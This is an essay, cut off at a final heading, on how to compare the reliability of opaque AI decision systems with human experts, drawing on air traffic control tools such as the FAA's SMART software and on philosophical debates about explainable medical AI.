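# Comparing the reliability of opaque AI decision systems with that of human experts

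## Opaque decision systems and the work of an air traffic controller

A decision system is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow how it gets from one to the other. Many machine-learning programs fit this description, and some now do work that trained experts used to do, such as reading medical images or driving. The obvious way to judge such a program is to compare its mistakes with the experts' mistakes.

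Suppose an aviation authority tries out an AI air traffic controller for several years, and aircraft under its control come too close together less often than aircraft under human control. Most of its instructions look sensible and a few look odd, but neither the authority nor the maker can explain why it turned a particular aircraft left at a particular moment. Supporters of adopting the system will point to its record, since passengers want a controller to have fewer dangerous events. Opponents will reply that the record covers only situations that have already come up, and that without an explanation nobody can tell whether a new situation resembles them. Both arguments assume that the rates of dangerous events were compared properly, which is harder to do than it seems.

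Reasoning can be closed to inspection for different causes. For example, a company may keep its program secret to protect it from competitors, but somebody inside the company may understand it well, and a regulator with the right powers could demand to see it.

Complexity is a worse obstacle because disclosure does not remove it. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers. An engineer can inspect every number and repeat the whole calculation without being able to explain why the network directed an aircraft left. Early research software for air traffic control mostly avoided this problem because it followed hand-written rules, and a reader could trace which rule had applied. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent research has moved towards methods such as deep reinforcement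 learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward.

A system may also give reasons that did not drive its decision. Language models, for instance, produce fluent justifications on request, and these can be plausible without accurately describing the calculation behind the decision. Suppose the AI controller's display reads "left turn to pass behind crossing traffic". An investigator can replay the situation without the crossing traffic. If the system still orders the left turn, the stated reason was at most part of the cause. This kind of opacity is easy to overlook because the reader thinks she already has an explanation.

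These differences affect what outsiders can check. A maker who keeps a program secret can also withhold its error record, while a network too complex for anyone to follow may still have a public error record.

### What an en route controller does

An en route controller manages aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the approach to the next. In the United States, 22 centers do this work. Each center consists of sectors, and one controller or a team handles each sector, as Daleo explains in *FAA Orders National Ground Stop*. A high-altitude sector can span more than 30,000 cubic miles, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, compared with a few cubic miles of airspace at the busiest airports.

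Controllers issue clearances, which are instructions to a pilot to fly a certain heading or to climb or descend to a certain level. Clearances are primarily meant to keep aircraft apart. NATS, the main British air traffic control company, uses a minimum separation of 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically, either of which is enough, on its Basic course for trainees. Two aircraft 2 miles apart laterally are therefore properly separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other, but a distance of 4 miles laterally and 600 feet vertically counts as a loss of separation. Controllers have little time to spare, because two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds.

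Instructors expect trainees to do more than maintain the minimum separation between aircraft. According to Carvell and colleagues' description of the course, trainees learn to give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, a pilot may want to climb through the level of another aircraft that is crossing their path. The trainee can clear the pilot to a level 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft and authorise the rest of the climb later. If the radio fails in between, the two aircraft remain separated. The trainee could instead clear the pilot for the whole climb and plan to intervene if the gap looks tight. On most days the aircraft would still stay separated, but this is poor controlling, and a count of losses of separation would not reveal it.

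Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controllers of the two sectors agree on where to hand it over and at what level it will arrive. A controller who delivers it at a different level creates a problem for the receiving controller, who may have other traffic there. A fair test of an AI controller therefore has to cover what happens in neighbouring sectors as well as in its own.

Pilots must obey clearances, often without being told the reasoning behind them, so a human controller is already rather opaque to them. A colleague or an investigator can usually see what a clearance was for, because she learned the same techniques as the controller. She would lose that advantage with an AI controller that found its own techniques.

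### Counting errors

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an error could have occurred, such as flight hours, miles or patients. The human benchmark is the error rate of human experts doing the same task in the same conditions.

Whether AI or human controllers appear more reliable can depend on whether their failures are counted per flight hour or per conflict, meaning a pair of aircraft on course to come too close. In an invented example, an AI controller works quiet night shifts and has one loss of separation in 100,000 flight hours, with 50 conflicts to resolve. Human controllers on the day shift have three losses in 100,000 flight hours, with 300 conflicts to resolve. The AI's failure rate is a third of the humans' per flight hour but twice theirs per conflict, at 2% against 1%. Flight hours are easier to count, but conflicts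 are closer to the controller's main job.

Errors also differ in kind. If the task is to spot conflicts, a miss is a real conflict that the system fails to report, and a false alarm is a reported conflict that did not exist. The next figures are also invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of aircraft checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real conflicts among them | 100 | 100 |
| Misses | 2 | 20 |
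| False alarms | 38 | 20 |
| All errors | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The two systems have equal error rates, but System A misses 2% of conflicts and System B misses 20%. If a miss does *w* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 2*w* + 38 for System A and 20*w* + 20 for System B. These totals are equal only when *w* is 1. If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the totals are 238 and 2,020, so System B does more than eight times as much harm as System A.

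A false alarm, however, may send an aircraft on a needless detour or distract a controller from a real danger. TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too near. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that the system is safe but prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than when engineers designed it in the 1980s.

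That example also shows the difference between accuracy and reliability. Accuracy on a test is the share of right answers on a fixed set of cases. Both systems in the table score 99.6%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99%. Reliability is how well a system keeps performing over time in the conditions where people use it. As traffic gets heavier, a warning system can produce more false alarms even if its rules stay the same.

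Much of the safety of the whole operation depends on things outside any single decision-maker's control. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures at every airport in the country. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, told Congress that a contractor's technician had forced through a change to a network router without knowing that the main fiber optic line had a fault. He said the change flooded a backup copper line with signals, and the network shut down (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The halt lasted nearly five hours and led to cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. In neither account did a controller make a wrong decision. An AI controller that took its data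 from the same network would have been useless for those hours, however low its error rate.

Safety also depends on how people react to a machine. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor at the Florida Institute of Technology, warned in Scientific American that those who depend on automation lower their guard. That is a pilot's judgement and not a measurement, but such a reaction could leave the operation no safer than before, even if the tool is accurate. A correct warning also helps only if someone can act on it in time. Warnings appeared on the tower's screens before the Washington collision of January 2025 but did not prevent it.

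### How far automation has gone

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but the controller has to work out what to do. The closest to an exception was ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, which was not yet in operation and used heuristics (hand-made rules of thumb) instead of recent AI methods. The same researchers have tested AI controllers on a version of the exam taken by British trainees, but only in simulation.

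Their claim concerns the controller's work. TCAS has long instructed pilots to climb or descend without a controller's involvement, though only as a last defence against collision and by fixed rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses AI, and developers have tested it in millions of simulated near misses. It can also instruct pilots to turn, which TCAS cannot.

On the ground, NATS has tested a system called Aimee at Heathrow. It monitors runways and taxiways through fixed cameras, processes transcripts of radio calls, and alerts a controller to possible conflicts. Andy Taylor, chief solutions officer at NATS and a former controller, said that developers could train it to detect the same things a controller looks for, such as whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. That would automate part of the controller's visual monitoring. Controllers still make the decision to move an aircraft, although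 Scientific American raised the possibility that Aimee might one day make it instead.

### The FAA's SMART software

The largest recent step is in planning. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already supplied route-planning software to airlines, a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. One of its products is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the FAA began using around Washington on 21 September and extended to all 22 en route centers on 10 November.

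SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where congestion will build up. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward suggestions to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or refuse them. Controllers continue to separate aircraft as before. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the software a planning layer. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, likewise said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool is for the traffic managers who organise the airspace as a whole, and that they make the decisions.

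SMART is not an AI controller, because a human makes the decision, though its critics sometimes write as if it were. But human control is less reassuring than Buckendorf suggests, because a manager cannot redo a calculation over 200 data streams before a flight leaves the gate. She can consider whether the suggestion looks reasonable, and if she has a record of earlier suggestions, she can go by how those turned out.

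Early figures from the FAA show that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. These figures measure efficiency, in line with the tool's purpose. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The figures do not provide an error rate, which would require the number of recommendations SMART made, the number that managers refused, and the number of accepted ones that made matters worse.

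Members of Congress have pressed for evidence of this sort since October. More than two dozen asked the FAA to pause the software because they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. A separate group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. Their letter, described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, also raised the fear that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word usually refers to text-generating programs inventing things, whereas the likelier error for forecasting software is a wrong forecast. The controllers' union said it had no role in the design, testing or introduction of SMART,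 according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

The nationwide expansion intensified the dispute because it came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* quotes a 24 November letter in which two dozen House Democrats called the system "largely untested" and complained of opacity. Their complaint about opacity concerned the FAA's handling of the rollout, not the software's reasoning. They also brought up the 13 November ground stop, but AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* notes that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system.

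This separation is the FAA's best argument, and it does limit the harm. If SMART forecasts badly, the immediate result is a late or roundabout flight, and a controller still keeps that flight clear of others. But a poor plan could still crowd a sector, and a heavy workload makes a controller more likely to miss a developing conflict. The separation also doesn't show whether SMART's recommendations are good.

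Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and that it had widened the trial because airspace users wanted to test other routes. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART could have helped planners route them around it. This is a hypothetical claim about a day chosen afterwards, so it is much weaker evidence than a forecast logged before the storm. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reported that he named no specific benchmarks.

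## Whether a good record can replace an explanation

Even if the AI controller has fewer losses of separation than human controllers, the authority still has to decide whether that record is enough to approve a system nobody can explain. Philosophers have mostly used medical examples to argue about this, because doctors have long relied on treatments without understanding how they worked.

### London's argument from medicine

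In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London published an influential defence of relying on the record. He starts from the view he opposes, which is that experts earn trust by explaining their decisions. He thinks this is a fair demand on structural engineers, who know how materials behave under load and can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness. Medicine, he argues, is different:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
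2. Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.
3. Expert judgement is opaque too. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so a doctor has to adjust for age or other illnesses. She may be unable to say how she weighed them, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.
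4. Tests can measure a system's accuracy even if nobody understands the system, and they are easier to run on software than on a doctor's judgement.

London concludes that tested accuracy should count for more than explainability. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss more diseases and harm its patients. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his description of a blanket preference for simpler models as "a lethal prejudice". They disagree with him, but they accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful objection to banning all opaque systems.

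As a limit on the argument, London wants regulators to approve a system only for the specific task on which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. London also wants developers to look for circumstances in which the system becomes inaccurate, and users to keep checking it after they adopt it. A good record in one quiet sector would therefore not qualify an AI controller for a busy sector with different routes.

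London also confines his conclusion to fields where people know little about the underlying causes, so it does not carry over to air traffic control unchanged. A computer can calculate fairly well where two aircraft will be in five minutes from their positions, speeds and headings, and the wind. That makes controlling closer to bridge building than to psychiatry, and an authority can reasonably ask for more explanation. But the authority can also use the same knowledge to check a clearance by calculating whether the resulting paths stay far enough apart, even if no one knows why the system chose that clearance.

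### What reliabilists require besides successes

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI. One of their examples is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their account, medical staff can justifiably trust a dose if the program is a reliable one. Their definition compares two programs that have both done well so far, one of them by luck:

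P(next results are right | reliable process) > P(next results are right | unreliable process that has been lucky)

Since the two programs could have identical records, a count of successes cannot show which is which. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for four kinds of evidence. The first, verification and validation, compares the program's output with known solutions and experimental data. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model. The other two are the program's history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement.

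Engineers could compare an AI air traffic controller's predicted flight paths with radar tracks, and change the wind data slightly to see whether its clearances changed wildly. Experienced controllers could review the clearances for poor technique, which a count of losses of separation can miss.

Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether people also need to see inside the program. They say their approach does not require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They are clearer that a reliable result does not settle what to do. If a program correctly warns that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may put safety first by giving antibiotics at once, and another by waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

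Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds the definition too weak, because a program would count as reliable if it were slightly better than a poor predecessor. For instance, a program that resolved 65% of conflicts between aircraft would count as reliable if the old one resolved 60%, but no authority would let either control aircraft. He also complains that nobody has specified how much validation or robustness a medical system needs.

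Grote objects to London's comparison with drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug will work about as well outside a trial as in it, if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. But a machine-learning system can fail in another hospital in the same city because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. Grote gives the example of a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

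His examples also include programs that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that many relied on cues such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

These cases support different remedies. The trouble in Thailand was obvious once staff tried the program there, and an explanation of its reasoning would not have fixed the poor lighting. The X-ray programs would have kept scoring well on any images with the same printed text, so exposing the flaw required finding out what the programs were using rather than doing more testing of the same kind.

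### The pneumonia model

Rich Caruana and colleagues described the most widely discussed case of this kind in 2015. A neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because people could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

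Invented figures show why a test would miss the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die under their usual care. The hospital's records contain only the 5% and 10% rates, so a model trained on them will estimate that asthmatic patients have half the risk of the others. It will also score well on further records from the same hospital, because those asthmatic patients had intensive care too. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, it may keep asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward, where 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 50.

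London replies that the model was right about who dies under existing treatment. It was wrong only as a guide to who needs care, which depends on what would happen if the treatment changed. The problem is not limited to asthma, he adds, because every patient's outcome reflects the treatment that patient received. Correcting the one weight that looks odd to a doctor therefore leaves the other weights uncorrected. With fuller records of treatment, he says, even a simple model would learn that asthmatic patients are in danger without intensive care.

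This reply still partly holds when nobody can see what the model learned. A careful regulator could notice that the test measured deaths under usual care, whereas the hospital wanted to decide who should get care. She could refuse approval on that ground without inspecting the model. But a predicted risk of death sounds like a sensible basis for allocating beds, and a good test score would give her no reason to doubt it.

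Caruana and colleagues could ask the right question because they knew about the asthma ranking. With a fully opaque model, a tester would have to think of asthma beforehand and compare predictions for patients who differed only in whether they had it. That is easy for one suspected factor, but medical records contain many factors, and the tester might never try the one that matters.

The same thing could happen in air traffic control. Suppose controllers leave extra room around student pilots, who therefore rarely come close to other aircraft. A system trained on those records could treat student flights as low risk and give them less room. London's limit protects against this only if whoever defines the approved task realises that the students' safe record depended on the extra room.

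### Whether the more accurate system gives better results

London's argument is about accuracy, but patients want better health, and in most hospitals a doctor decides what to do with a program's answer. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate program could help patients more if doctors understood it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well. Such aversion is more common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who regard it as opaque.

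A simple calculation shows how this could outweigh an advantage in accuracy. Suppose that doctors are right in 84% of cases on their own. An opaque system is right in 96% of cases, but doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable system is right in 93% of cases, and doctors follow it 90% of the time. If they ignore advice at random, the results are:

- opaque system: 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 84% = 90%
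- interpretable system: 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 84% = 92.1%

Doctors who rejected mostly wrong advice would do better than this with either system. Hatherley and colleagues show that such a reversal is possible, but cite no clinical trial in which it happened. The objection also matters less for an AI controller that issues clearances pilots have to obey than for a tool that suggests clearances to a human controller, who can ignore them.

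The argument so far assumes that a system people can understand must be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this a myth, as Hatherley and colleagues report. She argues that simpler models can match deep neural networks when the data are meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. People who can see what a model does may also notice mistakes in the data and build a better version. Rudin would keep opaque systems out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

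Grote doubts that very simple models can do everything medicine needs, since nearly all the recent breakthroughs came from deep learning. He favours deep networks with interpretable parts, such as a program for reading mammograms that compares a new image with earlier cases, as radiologists do.

Rudin's claim fits air traffic data better than medical images, because air traffic data already consist of positions, altitudes and speeds. An authority could ask the maker of an opaque controller to run the best interpretable program on the same traffic. If the interpretable program did as well, the authority would have little reason to accept the opaque one.

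### Explanations that come after the decision

A maker might instead keep the opaque system and add a second program to explain it. For a patient at high risk of kidney failure, the second program might attribute 25% of the prediction to age and 20% to high blood pressure. For an image, it might produce a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the result.

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that healthcare workers should be wary of such explanations and focus on whether the system is safe and effective. Experiments support their caution. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), whose work Grote describes, compared saliency maps of a trained network with maps of an untrained one whose settings were random. They also shuffled the labels on the training images so that a network could not learn the real connection between the two. A map that reflected what a network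 had learned should have changed in both tests, but often it did not. Other researchers later found the same problem with medical images.

Even a map that accurately shows which parts of a medical image influenced a program's decision has limited use. It doesn't show what the program found there, so it may not help a doctor who has already looked at that area and disagrees with the program.

Durán and Jongsma object more generally that the second program is also opaque, so it only moves the problem. This objection fits poorly with their own reliabilism. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque program that calculates doses, it can also justify trust in an opaque program that explains them. Someone would have to measure how often the explanations were correct, which Adebayo and colleagues' experiment partly tests.

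*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that these explanations only approximate a system's reasoning, but argues that they can help people understand how the system behaves, make doctors more accurate when they work with it, and help doctors justify their decisions. There was little evidence for better accuracy when Grote wrote in 2023. In one study, medical students learned from saliency maps to look at clues they would otherwise have missed, but the researchers said it was still unclear whether explanations reduced diagnostic errors. Grote knew of no study that had tested the benefits in realistic clinical conditions.

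Researchers can also investigate a decision without a second program. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues built a system to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and removed the influence of individual variables to see how the prediction changed. Testers can likewise replay an air traffic situation without the crossing aircraft, though they cannot try every combination of factors.

### The double-standard dispute

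People also explain their decisions afterwards, and are often wrong about why they acted. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) used this to argue that many proposed rules would require more transparency from AI than anyone requires from people. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defended the higher standard, arguing that machines malfunction because of poor design choices by people, so people must be able to examine the technical details and fix the fault.

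Günther and Kasirzadeh have good reason to want scrutiny, especially since a design fault can affect every copy of a program. But much of what they want to examine concerns how a system was built and tested rather than how it reached a particular decision. An authority can ask the maker which records it used for training, what it rewarded the system for and which situations it left out of its tests. The maker can answer these questions even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

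In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that both sides are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people, who should be able to explain a decision in terms that most others understand. Patients cannot follow a specialist's full reasoning without similar training, but they can reasonably accept her judgement by relying on medical schools, licensing boards and the agreement of other specialists. Ross suggests that similar institutions could certify opaque AI if no transparent process does the task equally well and the benefits justify the risks.

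However, other doctors can follow the specialist's reasoning, which is partly how a licensing board knows she is competent. Nobody can follow an opaque system's reasoning in this way. Ross recognises that certification would be hard to adapt, and proposes building several systems with different designs and training data to see whether they agree. Agreement would be useful evidence, though the systems could still make the same mistakes if all their data came from similar traffic.

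She also suggests, more tentatively, that a system's many passes through its training data might stand in for the years over which human experts prove themselves. This is much less convincing, because going over the same records a thousand times provides no evidence about situations missing from them.

### What a stated reason adds to a record

Suppose a controller says that she turned an aircraft left to pass behind crossing traffic. Her colleagues can check this against the radar picture before the outcome is known. They may find that she misread the other aircraft's level, and correct her before she acts on the mistake again. Her reason also suggests what she would do in other cases, since without the crossing traffic she would presumably have left the aircraft alone. A record of past outcomes provides none of this until something has gone wrong, and even then it may not reveal the mistaken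 belief.

Zerilli and colleagues' point about rationalisation only weakens this advantage. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement was a good one. The controller may have turned the aircraft out of habit and thought of the crossing traffic afterwards. If the traffic was there and the turn avoided it, the clearance was still justified, though her colleagues have learned less about what she will do next time.

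A separate program could often justify an AI air traffic controller's clearance by calculating that it keeps the aircraft apart. This calculation could not show whether the AI would respond sensibly to different traffic. The aviation authority would need either an accurate explanation or tests on many varied situations to establish that.

Some people want an explanation for a purpose unrelated to accuracy. Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2018) proposed that individuals should be able to get a clear explanation of a decision, especially if it has had unwanted consequences. Under the Asilomar principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. A low error rate may show that an authority was right to adopt a system, but an injured passenger cannot learn from it why her flight went wrong.

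Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners and other machines that they cannot fully explain. This answers a worry about who is accountable, but not about what the injured person gets to know. From recordings, she could at least learn what data the system received, what it ordered and whether anyone was using it outside its approved task. If the data were correct and the use was approved, she might never learn why the system gave the fatal instruction. Supporters of an opaque system have to accept this as a real disadvantage and argue that preventing more accidents outweighs it.

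A decision can also rest on an unacceptable reason without raising the error rate. Ross gives the example of a program that uses postal codes and colleges in a way that amounts to judging people by race. In a milder case, an air traffic control system might regularly favour some operators' aircraft over others that are equally urgent. Every flight could stay safely separated while the other operators bore most of the delays.

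### When controllers want explanations

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, put the question to eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector in which an AI system detected a conflict and advised them to turn one aircraft and change the level of another. The researchers then asked them about 11 purposes an explanation might serve. The table gives the answers for some of these purposes.

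| Situation | Wanted an explanation (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Seeing why it treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| Disagreeing with its advice | 4 |
| Doubting a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with its advice | 0, and 1 on request |

Few of the controllers wanted an explanation when they doubted the system. One said that somebody who already distrusts it will be sceptical of its explanations too. Others did not want to spend time on the system's reasoning once they had made up their minds. The controllers tended to rank safety as the most important of the 11 purposes, and reports and talks with supervisors as the least important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. They did want to know whether advice that looked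 unsafe reflected a calculated risk or a fault. The study involved eight people and an imaginary system, so it is better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each is.

Experiments with prototypes have found little support for giving controllers explanations during live work. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers in the European project ARTIMATION preferred a display that showed only the proposed solution to two that added information about the alternatives. Another European project, MAHALO, varied both how much the system revealed and how closely its advice matched the controller's own way of working. Only the match affected how controllers responded. A preference for less information does not show that controllers make better decisions without it, and it could also mean that the displays were badly designed. In a separate ARTIMATION test, controllers complained that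 explanations of predicted take-off delays left out what mattered to their work.

Timing explains some of the difference between the interviews and the experiments. Several of Fennedy and colleagues' controllers wanted a few keywords or a "Why?" button during live traffic, and more detail when they reviewed it later. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that lets controllers and instructors replay each conflict step by step to see which strategy the system chose and how it changed its plan. Its developers intend the replays for training and validation, because so much detail would be a burden in routine operations.

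Detail of this kind can reveal faults that an error count would miss. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed controllers two programs, Hawk and Falcon, directing simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon calculates the best set of plans for all the aircraft involved. The display marked which other aircraft each program was taking into account. Controllers could see that Hawk was allowing for one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, a speed at which it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. They also noticed that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Mistakes like these waste effort without necessarily bringing aircraft too close together.

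Procter and colleagues found that controllers' trust depended on whether a program appeared to direct aircraft competently, and that controllers could distrust a program even when it was safe and they could see how it worked. These findings are preliminary and come from programs whose methods engineers can describe. Developers of an opaque neural network would need another way to identify which aircraft influenced a clearance, and would have to test whether that method identified the right ones.

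## Choosing the human standard and measuring it from accident records

An authority that decides to rely on a record must choose which people's record the AI controller has to beat. It must then measure that record, which is difficult because most published safety figures count something other than controllers' mistakes.

### Which humans to compare with

The human benchmark can refer to different groups of people. In this invented table, an AI controller working alone loses separation in 14 of every 10,000 conflicts.

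| Human standard | Losses of separation per 10,000 conflicts | Is the AI (14) better? |
|---|---|---|
| Newly licensed controllers, working alone | 25 | Yes |
| Average controllers, working alone | 18 | Yes |
| Alert and rested controllers, working alone | 12 | No |
| The best tenth of controllers, working alone | 8 | No |
| Average controllers with a colleague and a conflict alarm | 6 | No |

A newly licensed controller may be too low a standard for an AI that might take over every position, even though the authority already lets her handle traffic. She will improve with experience, and most of her colleagues are already better than she is. An AI with 24 losses per 10,000 conflicts would beat the new controllers, but replacing the whole workforce with it would raise losses by a third, from 18 to 24.

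The average is a better guide to whether total losses would fall, as long as it weights each controller by the number of conflicts she handles. But a small group can make the average much worse than most people's performance. Suppose impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as other drivers, who have 1 crash per million miles. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 1.16 crashes per million miles is 20% safer than that average, but an unimpaired driver who switched to it would have 16% more crashes per mile.

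Whether to demand more than the average depends on what the authority could achieve without the AI. It cannot staff every sector with its best tenth, so rejecting the AI for falling short of them would leave passengers with average controllers. Tiredness is easier to fix. Homendy (2026) chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, she told Congress that American controllers have strictly enforced breaks but their supervisors do not. If longer breaks would reduce losses from 18 to 12, an authority should compare the AI with rested controllers, because it could have them by changing the roster.

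The last row of the table matters most if the AI would replace one member of a team. A colleague and an alarm catch two-thirds of the average controller's failures, which reduces 18 losses to 6. They might catch fewer of the AI's failures if, as Malmquist warned, people become less vigilant around automation. Eadicicco (2025), in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*, describes a 2005 study in which controllers detected incidents better manually than with an automated tool that was not fully reliable. If the colleague and the alarm caught only half of the AI's 14 failures, 7 losses would remain. The AI would be more accurate than the controller it replaced, but the operation would be slightly less safe. The authority should therefore compare the whole operation before and after the change when deciding whether to adopt the AI.

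### The standard in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a human standard for driverless cars. It received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

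The government published its draft principles on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation ran until 9 September. Beyond the Vote (2026), citing a letter to a parliamentary committee, reported that the government expects the full set of rules by late 2027.

The two Law Commissions that reviewed the subject considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault for an accident, and the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not.

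The Act would allow a higher standard, but the department chose to require only equivalence with careful and competent drivers. It argues that this is already above average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also wants to match a planned United Nations regulation, and notes that nobody has defined a higher standard. The chosen standard can itself be interpreted more or less strictly. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, takes it to mean a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, who would be much closer to the best drivers than to an ordinary careful one.

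The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It says that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and that collision rates vary between types of road. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions. Examiners will instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The department believes that vehicles that behave this way will be as safe as careful drivers overall. No figures support this judgement, and a car could behave well throughout its tests and still crash in a situation the tests left out. The government will monitor collisions every year, but that can reveal such a problem only after people have been hurt.

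Courts already judge human driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver, but they don't need a crash rate to decide whether someone drove carefully on one occasion. Measuring the crash rate of careful drivers requires dividing their crashes by the miles they drive. Police may record that a driver who crashed had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Under the draft principles, human data used for comparison should represent unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding drivers in similar places, so anyone making the comparison will have to estimate those miles.

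### What air traffic authorities count

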